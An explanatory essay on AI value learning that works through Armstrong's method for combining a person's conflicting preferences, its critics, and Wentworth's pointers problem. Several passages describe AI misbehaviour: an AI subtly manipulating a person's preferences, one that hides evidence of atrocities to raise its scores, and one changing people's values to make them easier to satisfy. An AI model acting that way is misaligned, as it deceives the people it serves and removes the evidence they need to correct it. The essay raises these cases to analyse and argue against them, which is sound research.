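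Sotala suggests that the brain may store its evaluation of a concept as affect, the feeling attached to that concept. Besides the rats that start wanting salt, he cites surveys of teenagers and adults. Teenagers' feelings about healthy and unhealthy behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. Adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. These correlations would also appear if the feelings were a result of the evaluation rather than the form in which the brain stores it.

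Sotala gives more specific evidence about how feelings change. A person who is outside alone at night begins to sort the surroundings into dangerous and safe, and a familiar route can suddenly seem unpleasant. Nora's judgement about the alley may therefore carry much more weight at midnight than at noon, although nothing else in her picture of the alley has changed. Feelings also spread. Someone who is afraid of snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest going. Sotala compares this to a reinforcement learning program, which learns that a situation is bad and passes part of that low value back to the situations that lead to it.

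The comparison is good, but it also shows that feelings need correction before they can serve as weights. Sotala takes the example from therapeutic writing, where the spreading fear is a problem for the patient to overcome, but a researcher who measured only affect would record that this person values not being invited anywhere.

Other experiments suggest that the brain evaluates the same action in more than one way. A well-known example is the two-step task, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and his co-authors published in 2011. A player first picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. The player then makes another choice, which may win money. Suppose the player picks the left symbol, reaches the right symbol's usual screen by the rarer route, and wins. A player acting purely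 from habit would tend to pick the left symbol again, because a win followed it. A player who plans with a model of the game picks the right symbol next, because it is more likely to lead back to the winning screen.

Participants' choices showed a mixture of the two. Nora may reach for the doughnut out of habit, because doughnuts have been rewarding before, even though the comparison she makes when she pictures her old age favours not eating it. Only the comparison is clearly a partial preference. The habit doesn't involve comparing imagined situations, so a researcher who followed Armstrong's definition strictly would leave it out, while Kosoy's formula, which works from behaviour, would tend to count it among her goals.

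Daw's brain scans, however, complicate the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, reflected both kinds of evaluation, although we would expect only the habitual kind if the systems were simply separate. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher have gone further and argued from several imaging studies that part of the lower frontal lobe represents the value of very different things, such as food and money, on a common scale. This is plausible because the brain must somehow compare unlike things to choose between them. But scans average over very large numbers of neurons, and two rewards can activate the same place without the neurons there using the same scale.

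More recent work has not settled how many evaluations there are. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference in their review, each supported by psychological research: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers aren't necessarily separate evaluations. Some formal models in the review represent a person as several interacting selves with different time horizons, while others keep a single set of preferences and extend it to cover temptation and self-control, for example by letting a person prefer a menu without dessert. Both kinds of model can represent someone who is tempted and resists, so conflict doesn't show that the brain contains more than one evaluator.

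Even if Levy and Glimcher are right, a common signal would probably not supply the weights that Armstrong needs. It would measure how strongly an option attracts Nora at the moment of choice, after habit, hunger and her thoughts about old age have all influenced her. To get a weight for each judgement, a researcher would have to record the signal while Nora imagined one comparison at a time, away from the doughnut stall.

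## Combining judgements that conflict

The researcher now has a long list of Nora's judgements, each with a weight. An AI that plans her Friday needs those judgements combined.

Armstrong's procedure turns the whole list into a single utility function in four steps:

1. Group similar judgements. Ten answers to differently worded questions about doughnuts become one judgement with an average weight.
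2. Extend each judgement to a ranking of all possible worlds, using only the respect in which Nora made the comparison.
3. Normalise the rankings, which means putting their scores on comparable scales.
4. Multiply each ranking's scores by the weight of the judgement and add them up.

Armstrong wants the result to be adequate, not elegant. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an early version of the procedure, he asks only that the result avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong value has a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. He thinks elegant theories either leave out most of what people value, as theories that count only pleasure do, or are thorough analyses of a tiny part of it.

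He also knows that people's preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he still wants to turn them into one. He wants a result that won't drift, and a utility function is easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other kinds of goal. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather fix a carefully made version than let an unstable one change until it settles. One reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that a utility function was the right form for everything. For example, a designer who wants a robot to accept correction would have to translate that property of its decision-making into scores for states of the world, and each translation could introduce errors.

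### Extending a judgement to every world

Nora's fear of a mugging in the alley might become a dislike of violence and theft in all possible worlds. The extended ranking covers every world but still does not depend on music or doughnuts. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could extend rankings in this way. A reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

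*Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* describes how to turn simple judgements into scores. If each extra friend at the dance adds one unit, Nora's evenings with zero to five friends there score −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Any world that the judgement doesn't compare with another scores 0. Some judgements go round in a circle, such as the view that Australian cities get nicer as one travels clockwise along the coast. Armstrong gives all the members of a circle the same score.

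A commenter described a serious problem with centring every line of worlds on zero. Someone might think that more social connection is better when everybody has food, water and shelter, and that in extreme poverty it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. The first judgement compares good worlds with each other and the second compares bad ones, but the recipe gives both sets the same average score. The researcher can correct this by asking the person to compare a good world with a bad one, but has to notice that the comparison is missing.

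The problem appears even in Armstrong's worked example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot judges some positions on the belt to be better for an egg than others, but it has no judgement that compares an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive scores, although common sense suggests that none should.

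### When does a sum produce a compromise?

Armstrong thinks contradictions are less of a problem than they seem, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. He expects the weighted sum to produce such compromises naturally.

Suppose Nora can spend Friday only dancing, only eating sweet things, or doing some of each:

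| Evening | Dancing score | Sugar score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dancing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only sugar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the mixed evening wins by 0.7 to 0.5. It still wins if neither weight is more than 7/3 times the other. But if the researcher multiplies the sugar scores by ten, the totals are 10 for only sugar, 7.7 for the mix and 1 for only dancing. Steiner uses almost this case as an example of a bad way to combine preferences. He likes both dancing and the taste of sugar, and finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually.

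Now suppose the best doughnuts are on the other side of town, so a mixed evening includes two long bus rides and scores only 0.4 on each count. Its average is 0.4, while the other evenings still average 0.5. No weights that add up to one would make the mix win, because the larger weight is at least 0.5, which gives one of the single-minded evenings a score of at least 0.5. A rule that ranks evenings by the lower of their two scores would choose the mix, by 0.4 to 0.

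A weighted sum therefore produces a compromise only when the compromise is good enough. The altruist's case works because gaming presumably satisfies most of the violent urge while taking little away from the charity work. *Toy model piece 2: combining short and long range partial preferences* gives one example that produces a compromise and one that doesn't. In a world of 100 people, someone thinks that more smiling is always better, but also that it becomes creepy when nearly everyone smiles. After normalisation, each extra smile adds 0.02 under the first judgement, and each smile beyond the 94th subtracts about 4.8 under the second. With equal weights, the best number of smiling people is exactly 94. If the person instead thinks that smiles are bad, except that each one beyond the 94th is good, there is no compromise. The best number is 0 with equal weights, and jumps to 100 if the second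 judgement has more than about 1.93 times the weight of the first.

Choosing an extreme isn't always a mistake. Suppose Nora could toss a coin between an evening of only dancing and an evening of only sugar. Her expected score would be 0.5 for both dancing and sugar, which is better than the mix's 0.4 for each. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) describes a natural condition for combining experts: if two experts both prefer one option to another, their combination should too. A weighted sum of expected scores always meets this condition. A rule that takes the lower score of each possible outcome does not. It gives the coin toss 0, because either evening scores 0 on one count, and so it prefers the mix. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if several people's preferences over gambles and their combined preference all obey the axioms of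 expected utility, and the combined preference respects unanimity, then the combination must be a weighted sum.

This is a good argument for adding, but it depends on an average of 0.5 being worth having. It may be over many Fridays, since Nora could dance one week and have doughnuts the next. But if she is choosing how to spend the rest of her life, she will get only one of the two outcomes.

### Putting the scores on one scale

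Multiplying the sugar scores by ten changed Nora's evening but not her liking for sugar. The three evenings kept the same order, and the mix was still 70 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Normalisation removes these arbitrary differences in units. Armstrong "somewhat arbitrarily" chose mean-max, which divides each judgement's scores by the gap between its best option and its average option. For the three evenings in the table, mean-max treats dancing and sugar equally whether or not the sugar scores are multiplied by ten.

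Mean-max gives a large spread to a judgement that condemns one world out of many, and a small spread to one that praises a single world above all others. Armstrong considers this desirable because following the first judgement rules out only one world, while following the second rules out all but one.

However, the average depends on which options are on the list. Suppose seven more halls open with different bands, each offering an evening that scores 1 for dancing and 0 for sugar. The average score rises to 0.87 for dancing and falls to 0.17 for sugar. The gap between best and average becomes 0.13 for dancing and 0.83 for sugar, so dancing now counts more than six times as much as sugar. Only dancing now totals 7.7, the mix 6.2 and only sugar 1.2. Nora's tastes are the same and every evening in the table is still available, but the AI now chooses only dancing instead of the mix. Grouping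 similar evenings before normalising would prevent this, though someone would have to decide which evenings are similar.

The alternative is to use judgements in which Nora compares the two things herself, for example that an extra hour of dancing is worth a month without doughnuts. The researcher then no longer chooses the scale, but people's answers may not be reliable enough. A commenter on the robot example pointed out that people struggle to use a scale consistently over several orders of magnitude and aren't aware of it. They wanted a model that could learn about such errors from evidence other than people's answers.

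### Fitting instead of adding

Armstrong later concluded that normalising and adding fails even when every judgement has the same weight. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why. Suppose Nora makes five judgements, each with a weight of 1. She prefers dancing to the cinema, the cinema to staying in, dancing to staying in, the cinema to laundry, and the cinema to filling in her tax return. Each judgement adds ½ to the score of the option she prefers and subtracts ½ from the other. Dancing and the cinema both score 1, although she judged dancing to be better. If she also prefers the cinema to ironing, the cinema moves ahead of dancing merely because she has compared it with more chores.

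The judgement that dancing is better than staying in causes a different problem. It already follows from two of the other judgements, but adding it widens the gap between dancing and staying in from 1 to 2.

Armstrong's solution is to look for one utility function U that fits all the comparisons as well as possible. For a single comparison of weight w, the penalty for a bad fit is

w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

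and the procedure chooses the U with the smallest total penalty. In this example, if the cinema scores 0, dancing scores 2/3, staying in scores −2/3, and laundry and the tax return score −1 each. Dancing is now ahead of the cinema, and more comparisons with chores won't change that. The gap between dancing and staying in is 4/3, which lies between the 2 that two separate steps of 1 would imply and the 1 that she gave when she compared them directly.

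This is a clear improvement, because the utility function now depends on all the comparisons together and not on how often each option appears. However, the method uses the weight as both the size of the gap and the importance of getting the gap right. Armstrong says that for people these generally seem to be the same thing, but Nora may be completely certain that she slightly prefers an aisle seat. The method also doesn't solve the problem of separate sets of worlds, because it still gives two sets the same average when no chain of comparisons connects them.

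### Preferences about the kind of person to be

Armstrong noticed that he doesn't want to treat all his preferences the same way. He values reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, and he would accept working on only one of them if that maximised a weighted sum of the two. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if he never read again, however generous he became.

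For such preferences, which he calls identity preferences, he proposed a soft minimum. This is an average that gives more weight to whichever score is lower. If G is the score for generosity, R is the score for reading, and both matter equally, his formula is

(G e^(−G) + R e^(−R)) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

For Nora's evenings, the soft minimum gives 0.27 for only dancing and 0.4 for the mix with the long bus rides, so it ranks the compromise higher, unlike the sum. But it gives so little weight to high scores that it can fall when one of them rises. If an evening without sugar became so good that its dancing score rose from 1 to 3, the soft minimum would fall from 0.27 to 0.14. Another standard version, −log(e^(−G) + e^(−R)), always rises when either score rises. It also ranks the mix higher, though only narrowly, at −0.29 against −0.31.

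Armstrong's robot also has an identity preference. If asked before it starts work alongside an identical robot, it values a cube put in the right bin equally, whichever robot puts it there. Once they have started, it cares much more about its own contribution until it has caught up with the other robot. A plain sum represents the preferences the robot predicts, and a soft minimum represents the ones it will have. Armstrong suggests using the soft minimum if the robot wants its future preferences to count and is simply wrong about what they will be.

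*Relative exchange rate between preferences* drops the idea of choosing in advance between a sum and a soft minimum. It proposes that the AI instead copy how the person trades one preference off against another at different levels of satisfaction. Economists describe how someone would swap grapes for potatoes in much the same way. Nora may give up a lot of sugar for her first hour of dancing and almost none for her fifth. Copying her trade-offs is better than imposing a formula on her, but it requires many more judgements, including some about situations far from her present one.

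### Doing without a single scale

All these methods assume that, for any two evenings, Nora's judgements determine either which is better or that they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is often false. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. These options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, meaning they neither preferred one option nor regarded the two as equal.

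The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected score. A set with one function for dancing and one for sugar doesn't rank any two evenings in the table, because the two functions always order them differently. It does rank the coin toss above the mix at 0.4, and it would rank any evening in the table above one with neither dancing nor sugar.

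Hundreds of judgements will rarely all agree, so a rule that requires agreement will seldom help an AI choose. A researcher could instead consider a narrower set of weighted sums. Suppose Nora's answers show only that neither dancing nor sugar matters more than twice as much to her as the other. Every weighted sum within that range puts the original mix, at 0.7, above both of the other evenings, though the sums disagree about whether only dancing is better than only sugar. An AI could then recommend the mix with some confidence. If the mix was unavailable, it could ask Nora which of the other two evenings she prefers.

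The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in a hard choice, neither option is better and they aren't equally good, but they can still be compared. She says that they are *on a par*. If two careers were exactly equal for someone, an extra hundred dollars a year in one should settle the choice. In a hard choice it usually doesn't, which shows that the careers weren't equal. On Chang's view, a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. If Chang is right, there is no fact about which career Nora should choose until she commits to one, so an AI would do better to tell her that the options are on a par and let her decide than to calculate an answer.

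Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, *commensurates* the evaluations as far as the context allows, and then *decides*. The second stage can use methods other than addition. Nora, for example, might look for the best dance among those that carry less than a 5 per cent risk to her ankle, or give one value absolute priority over another. Some options may remain unranked. The model keeps the reasons for a choice, which Sotala complained that a utility function leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't always go through all three stages, since they can store a preference and act on it from habit.

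Armstrong's case for a utility function has some force against these proposals. Suppose an AI has no preference between a dance ticket and a box of doughnuts. It swaps the ticket for the doughnuts, then swaps the doughnuts for a ticket to the same dance with a worse view of the band. Neither swap seemed bad, but the AI now has a worse ticket than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but then it and any agent that takes over its goals must remember those options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a useful representation has to be compact, because a bare list of comparisons gives little guidance in new situations, but they regard utility functions as approximations at best. On that view, one could reasonably use a utility function for choosing between doughnuts and dancing but not for choosing a country.

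Incomplete preferences wouldn't remove the need for the earlier steps either. One commenter on value learning pointed out that a partial ranking still ranks things in the person's own picture of the world, so an AI would have to find out what those things are.

### Parts of a person or models of a person

How to combine judgements also depends on what is in conflict. Steiner had written about different models of a person that agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. In a discussion with Steiner, Steven Byrnes, who studies how human motivation works with AI safety in mind, suggested saying more simply that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict. In the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by causing the death of one, their dislike of killing conflicts with their preference for saving lives. Byrnes called this basically a "subagent" perspective,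 in which a person consists of parts with their own goals.

Steiner accepted the wording but not the picture of subagents. Some behaviour fits that picture, as when people reward themselves for doing chores or hide temptations from themselves. But he thought most conflicts are more like those between several descriptions of one thermostat, which contain no information about each other and have no way to negotiate. He felt no urge to settle the trolley problem by an internal bargain, pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. People who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen mostly distinct ones, while he had in mind about ten thousand models that mostly overlap.

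Byrnes replied that Steiner was thinking about how an AI would model what a person wants, while he himself was thinking about the machinery that produces human motivation. He had only meant to point out a parallel between the two discussions. Steiner granted that his reply might not have shown that he understood this, but he still didn't think the parallel was very deep.

This difference affects how Nora's judgements should be combined. If she has a dancing part and a sugar part, it is natural to give each a fair share, perhaps on alternate Fridays, and a minimum rule does something similar. If she has thousands of overlapping models, there is no reason to give each one a share, and the greater danger is double counting. Her wishes to be fit, to be slim, to live long and to avoid diabetes may be four descriptions of nearly the same concern. Adding them would give that concern four times the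 influence, just as her redundant judgement about staying in widened a gap that was already there. Grouping similar judgements therefore determines how many times each concern counts.

### Preferences about preferences

The list also contains Nora's meta-preferences, such as her wish to care less about doughnuts. Armstrong treats these separately because they change the weights of other preferences rather than scoring outcomes directly.

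Suppose a person's liking for doughnuts has a weight of 3, and her wish to care less about them has a weight of 1. In the simplest version, the wish reduces the liking to 2. If the wish had a weight of 4, the liking would fall to 0, not −1, because rejecting a desire is different from wanting the opposite. Armstrong's example is someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight", which counts against a desire to be slim but doesn't express a desire to be fat.

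The same rule would apply to Nora's fear of flying. If the fear has a weight of 5 and her wish to be rid of it has a weight of 2, the fear might count for 3 when the AI considers whether she should take a job that involves travel, but for the full 5 when it predicts how her next flight will feel.

The robot in the example has a fairly weak meta-preference that only judgements involving the bins should matter. Its judgements about the conveyor belt have even smaller weights, so the meta-preference reduces those weights to zero, which removes the odd scores for eggs on the belt. Another meta-preference, that eggs and cubes should be treated symmetrically, moves their weights closer together without making them equal.

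### Levels and loops

Meta-preferences can conflict too, and can apply to each other. Armstrong therefore arranges them in levels, so that each one applies only to preferences at lower levels. The AI combines the highest level first, uses the result to adjust the weights on the next level, and works down to ordinary preferences, such as those about doughnuts and dancing. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. For example, if Nora vaguely feels that she ought to meet some formal standard of behaviour, that feeling needn't outweigh her love for a particular person.

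Without levels, a preference can change its own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so it would increase its own weight, while "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so it would reduce its own weight.

Armstrong's earlier version allowed loops between different values but set each value's effect on its own weight to zero. The AI puts the values in some order and adjusts each by those that come before it, never letting a weight fall below zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose Nora has one principle, with a weight of 2, that she should trust her spontaneous wants over her rules, and another, with a weight of 1, that she should trust her rules over her wants. Each principle reduces the other's weight by its own current weight. If the pro-wants principle comes first, it stays at 2 and the pro-rules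 principle falls to 0. If the pro-rules principle comes first, it stays at 1 and the pro-wants principle falls to 1. The averages are 1.5 for the pro-wants principle and 0.5 for the pro-rules principle. The method always gives an answer, and neither principle can increase its own weight. But there is no reason to expect the average to match what Nora would want, and Armstrong said that this part of the mathematics contained no real insight. His later agenda leaves contradictory preferences that refer to themselves as an open problem.

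People can also have preferences about the procedure. Nora might want it to give less weight to judgements on which her answers vary a lot, and the robot has a preference of this kind. The AI carries out the synthesis once by the standard method and once by the method the person prefers, then blends the two utility functions. The blend depends on the weight of the preference and on a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose this default, and so decides how much influence a person has over the method. Armstrong also excludes preferences about what the final utility function should look like. Nora can ask the AI to give extra weight to simple preferences, but she can't require the result to be simple.

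Many people want to settle their contradictions by thinking them through, and *Toy model #6* suggests making this reasoning an explicit part of the procedure, again using short hypothetical questions. But someone may want to believe any long theory that sounds convincing. If the AI gave that meta-preference full weight, a persuasive speaker could put almost anything into the person's values, and the restrictions on how the researcher may question the person would achieve nothing.

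### Are people any good at this?

Steiner doubts that people can supply these rules. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he observes that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if followed. If he doesn't trust an AI, adding more steps of reasoning about reasoning makes him trust it less. He thinks Armstrong needs these steps because the procedure has no overall model of the person to keep the judgements consistent, so it keeps returning to isolated answers. This approach would work very well if people were reliable about the principles for combining their preferences, but he thinks they aren't.

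The objection is strongest against abstract rules. Nora may sincerely say that her considered views should always override her impulses, but an AI that followed this literally might never let her have a doughnut or stay for one more song. She is probably more reliable about particular cases. She can tell that a life of staying in and eating sugar would be a bad compromise, even if she couldn't state the rule that excludes it. Steiner also relies on this kind of knowledge. He later writes that an AI should learn people's meta-preferences, including how they want others to model them, from what they say and do, and should expect these preferences to conflict and to apply only within limits. He calls learning them a pit full of unsolved problems. For example, a language model can easily state that it is bad to call bank robbery good, but it can't easily change how it models a user to match the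 user's description of how they want to be modelled.

Another worry is that the procedure would make a person's present meta-preferences permanent. A commenter on *A theory of human values* was concerned that Armstrong's scheme uses each person's own meta-preferences to settle their final values, and would have worried less if the person were a moral philosopher such as William MacAskill. Armstrong accepts that the result won't be a philosophical ideal. A bigot will get a bigoted utility function, and people who have reflected a lot will get a more principled one because they already have strong preferences for principle.

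It isn't always clear which judgements are meta-preferences. When Armstrong tried the approach informally on his own feelings about Star Wars, he found that one of his supposed meta-preferences was partly subconscious and another looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category was unclear, this part of the agenda needed improvement. Misclassifying a judgement can change the result, because meta-preferences change weights while ordinary preferences are added up.

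Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, and that any sensible version of the procedure will avoid disaster. One reason is that the list includes very general judgements. If a strange combination of views about pain and autonomy implied that everyone should be killed, Nora's strong objection to killing everyone would count against it. The small examples in this section give his hope only limited support. Changing the normalisation or the list of halls changed Nora's evening, though no version of it was a disaster. With larger decisions, the same changes could matter much more, and cautious rules for unfamiliar situations would have to limit the damage.

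### When the person says no

If the AI tells Nora what she really values, she may well answer that no machine is going to tell her that. Armstrong calls this reaction "You're not the boss of me!" and thinks almost everyone has it to some degree. It would be a preference against any result the procedure produced, so no result could satisfy it.

He suggests ignoring the reaction if it would be equally strong whatever the result. If some results or ways of presenting them provoke a weaker reaction, the AI can treat the reaction as one more preference and weigh it against the others. Nora may also object to having the result imposed on her rather than to its content. In that case she could help make it, for instance by correcting a first draft.

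Armstrong also raised the possibility that, if the utility function were fairly safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result when they wanted to. The reader argued that people might learn over time that being capricious did them no good, whereas if they discovered the manipulation, they would trust the AI less and rebel more. The reader has the better argument, because although Nora's refusal might be pride, it might also be the only sign that the AI has misread her, and an AI that talked her out of it would remove that evidence.

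A researcher could try to tell the two apart by having the AI show Nora several drafts without saying which one it had computed from her judgements. The others would be deliberately altered, perhaps by reversing her preference between dancing and sleep. If she rejected all the drafts equally strongly, she would probably be objecting to the whole exercise. If she accepted an altered draft and rejected the computed one, the researcher would have good reason to recheck the list.

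## Applying the judgements outside the person's own picture of the world

Nora's combined judgements are about dances, doughnuts, friends and buses as she pictures them. An AI that acts on these judgements will plan with its own model of the world, which should be more accurate than hers and may divide the world up differently. It will also face choices about things she has never pictured.

### Caring about things one never observes

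Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures from possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news, and in another there is none. The pictures probably don't show the difference, so he ranks the worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the world without genocide. If some pictures do show mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, he ranks that world low. The AI may then conclude that he wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

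Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nora would score a world without a genocide at 100 and a world with one at 0. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden genocide in any world whose pictures look normal. She therefore gives every normal-looking world 99, whether or not it contains a genocide, and gives 0 to any world whose pictures show the graves. An AI that maximised her scores would gain 99 points by keeping the graves out of the pictures and nothing by preventing killings that nobody photographed.

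Statisticians call a variable *latent* if people infer it from other things and never observe it directly. Wentworth argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables. Light reaches Nora's eyes, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. In his formal version, an ideally rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

E[u(X) | action],

where X stands for latent variables in the person's model of the world. The expectation is the person's estimate of how good things will be. The utility u(X) is how good they are, and the person may never learn it. Wentworth might hope, for example, that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out.

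This limits what we can learn from behaviour, even when the person makes no mistakes. Nora may care about the happiness of people whom none of her choices will ever affect, so we can't tell from her choices how much she cares. She may never have thought of these people. Wentworth compares a world-model to a program that calculates a quantity only when it is needed. On this view, a person's values can depend on quantities the person has never calculated.

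Asking Nora to rank the AI's possible actions, rather than pictures of the results, would help only if she could foresee what those actions would lead to. Some actions might not fit into her picture of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to serve u(X) itself rather than the person's estimate of it, but X is defined within the person's model, and parts of that model may match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do if there are no ghosts. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

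Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Solving it means finding which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means. Some variables, such as "perpetual motion machine", have no counterpart, but "tree" clearly does. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

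### Separating the difficulties

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about which difficulty it described, so Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated several. Nobody can inspect a whole world, which would be a problem even if the AI shared all of Nora's concepts. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns whether her behaviour identifies her values. An AI that is still uncertain about her values may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Demski takes Wentworth's main subject to be *ontology mismatch*, where even an AI that had extracted her values and beliefs precisely might not know how to act on them, because they are about things its own model doesn't contain.

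Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but he says many psychologists see it as a set of symptoms that strengthen one another. A model with one hidden condition can be simpler and faster to use, so it makes sense for a brain to adopt it even if no such condition exists. Suppose people who couldn't understand the more detailed account asked an AI that had only that account to get rid of depression. The AI shouldn't just convince them that depression was gone. It also shouldn't adopt their cruder model, because it would then treat patients less well.

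He proposes that the AI use models which, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. People already defer in this way. Demski describes a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a psychology doctorate and a recent Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Someone might reasonably trust this psychiatrist's opinion of how depressed they are more than their own. The test is whether people expect the AI's estimate to match the truth. If the AI only had to match people's own estimates, it could succeed by fooling them.

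This is a better standard than a literal translation, because people can apply it to concepts they don't fully understand. But the standard depends on how they come to trust the AI. Patients can partly check a psychiatrist's theory by seeing whether they get better, but people would have no such check on a claim about the happiness of a mind very unlike a human one.

Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example. In the easy version, if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts, and someone who already knows how they would live without them can live that way. In the harder version, a community explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. A member who learned that there were no ghosts might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop every value that ghosts had explained, which would leave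 physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Before learning the truth, they don't trust themselves to react well, so an AI that correctly predicted their reaction still wouldn't know whether to act on it.

### Matching concepts between models

Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem about when one model is certain to contain another model's concept (*Natural Latents*, 2025). Two reasoners, Nora and an AI, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each reasoner's variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. By the theorem, Nora can be sure that the AI's variable determines hers, whichever variable the AI uses, if and only if X₁ alone determines her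 variable and X₂ alone does too. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*.

The temperature of a gas is approximately one. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas gives the temperature, and once someone knows it, the details of one portion say almost nothing about the other. The proof is short:

- Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common passes through the AI's variable. Nora can read hers from either part alone, so it belongs to what they have in common, and the AI's variable must determine it.
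- The AI is also free to use X₁ itself as its variable, or X₂. Nora's variable therefore has to follow from each of them, or she would have no guarantee.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

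This explains why people and AIs could share many concepts without having the same brain. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem assumes that Nora and the AI make the same predictions about the two parts. Someone who expects to hear a ghost in both the attic and the cellar makes predictions that the AI doesn't share, so the theorem doesn't apply to their concept of a ghost. Even when a natural latent exists, someone still has to find the function that computes Nora's variable from the AI's.

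One reviewer of Wentworth's original post outlined a way to keep values fixed while theories change. The person's values are represented by a reward function *r* over the states of a rough model that leaves most details open. Each detailed theory must come with a map *m* from its own states to those of the rough model, so the reward in a detailed state *s* is *r(m(s))*. If Nora's rough model includes only whether a friend is happy or unhappy, each competing theory of the brain can have its own map of which brain states count as happy. This works as long as some accurate theory has such a map, but otherwise the AI faces Wentworth's dilemma again.

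One commenter argued that an advanced AI would understand what people mean by English words, and so could use language to find the matching variables in its own model. Another replied that the AI might use "fusion power generator" for an abstract account of the most efficient way to do fusion, while his own concept was more concrete and included safety guidelines. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes the general problem that people and AIs can connect the same word with different attributes or priorities, and that this difference can stay hidden while they appear to agree. Correcting it may also require changes to related concepts.

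Experiments on AI models suggest that a list of a model's concepts can depend partly on chance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes another network's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a long list, many of which people can interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting values. In one case, the autoencoders each had 131,000 features for part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent were shared between runs. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activity, but not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

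Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of an older model, GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. The two studies used different models and settings, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and these accounted for most of the features' contribution to predicting the next word. A smaller group almost never reappeared, and more of these responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the network's activity in each run, although each run divided that region differently.

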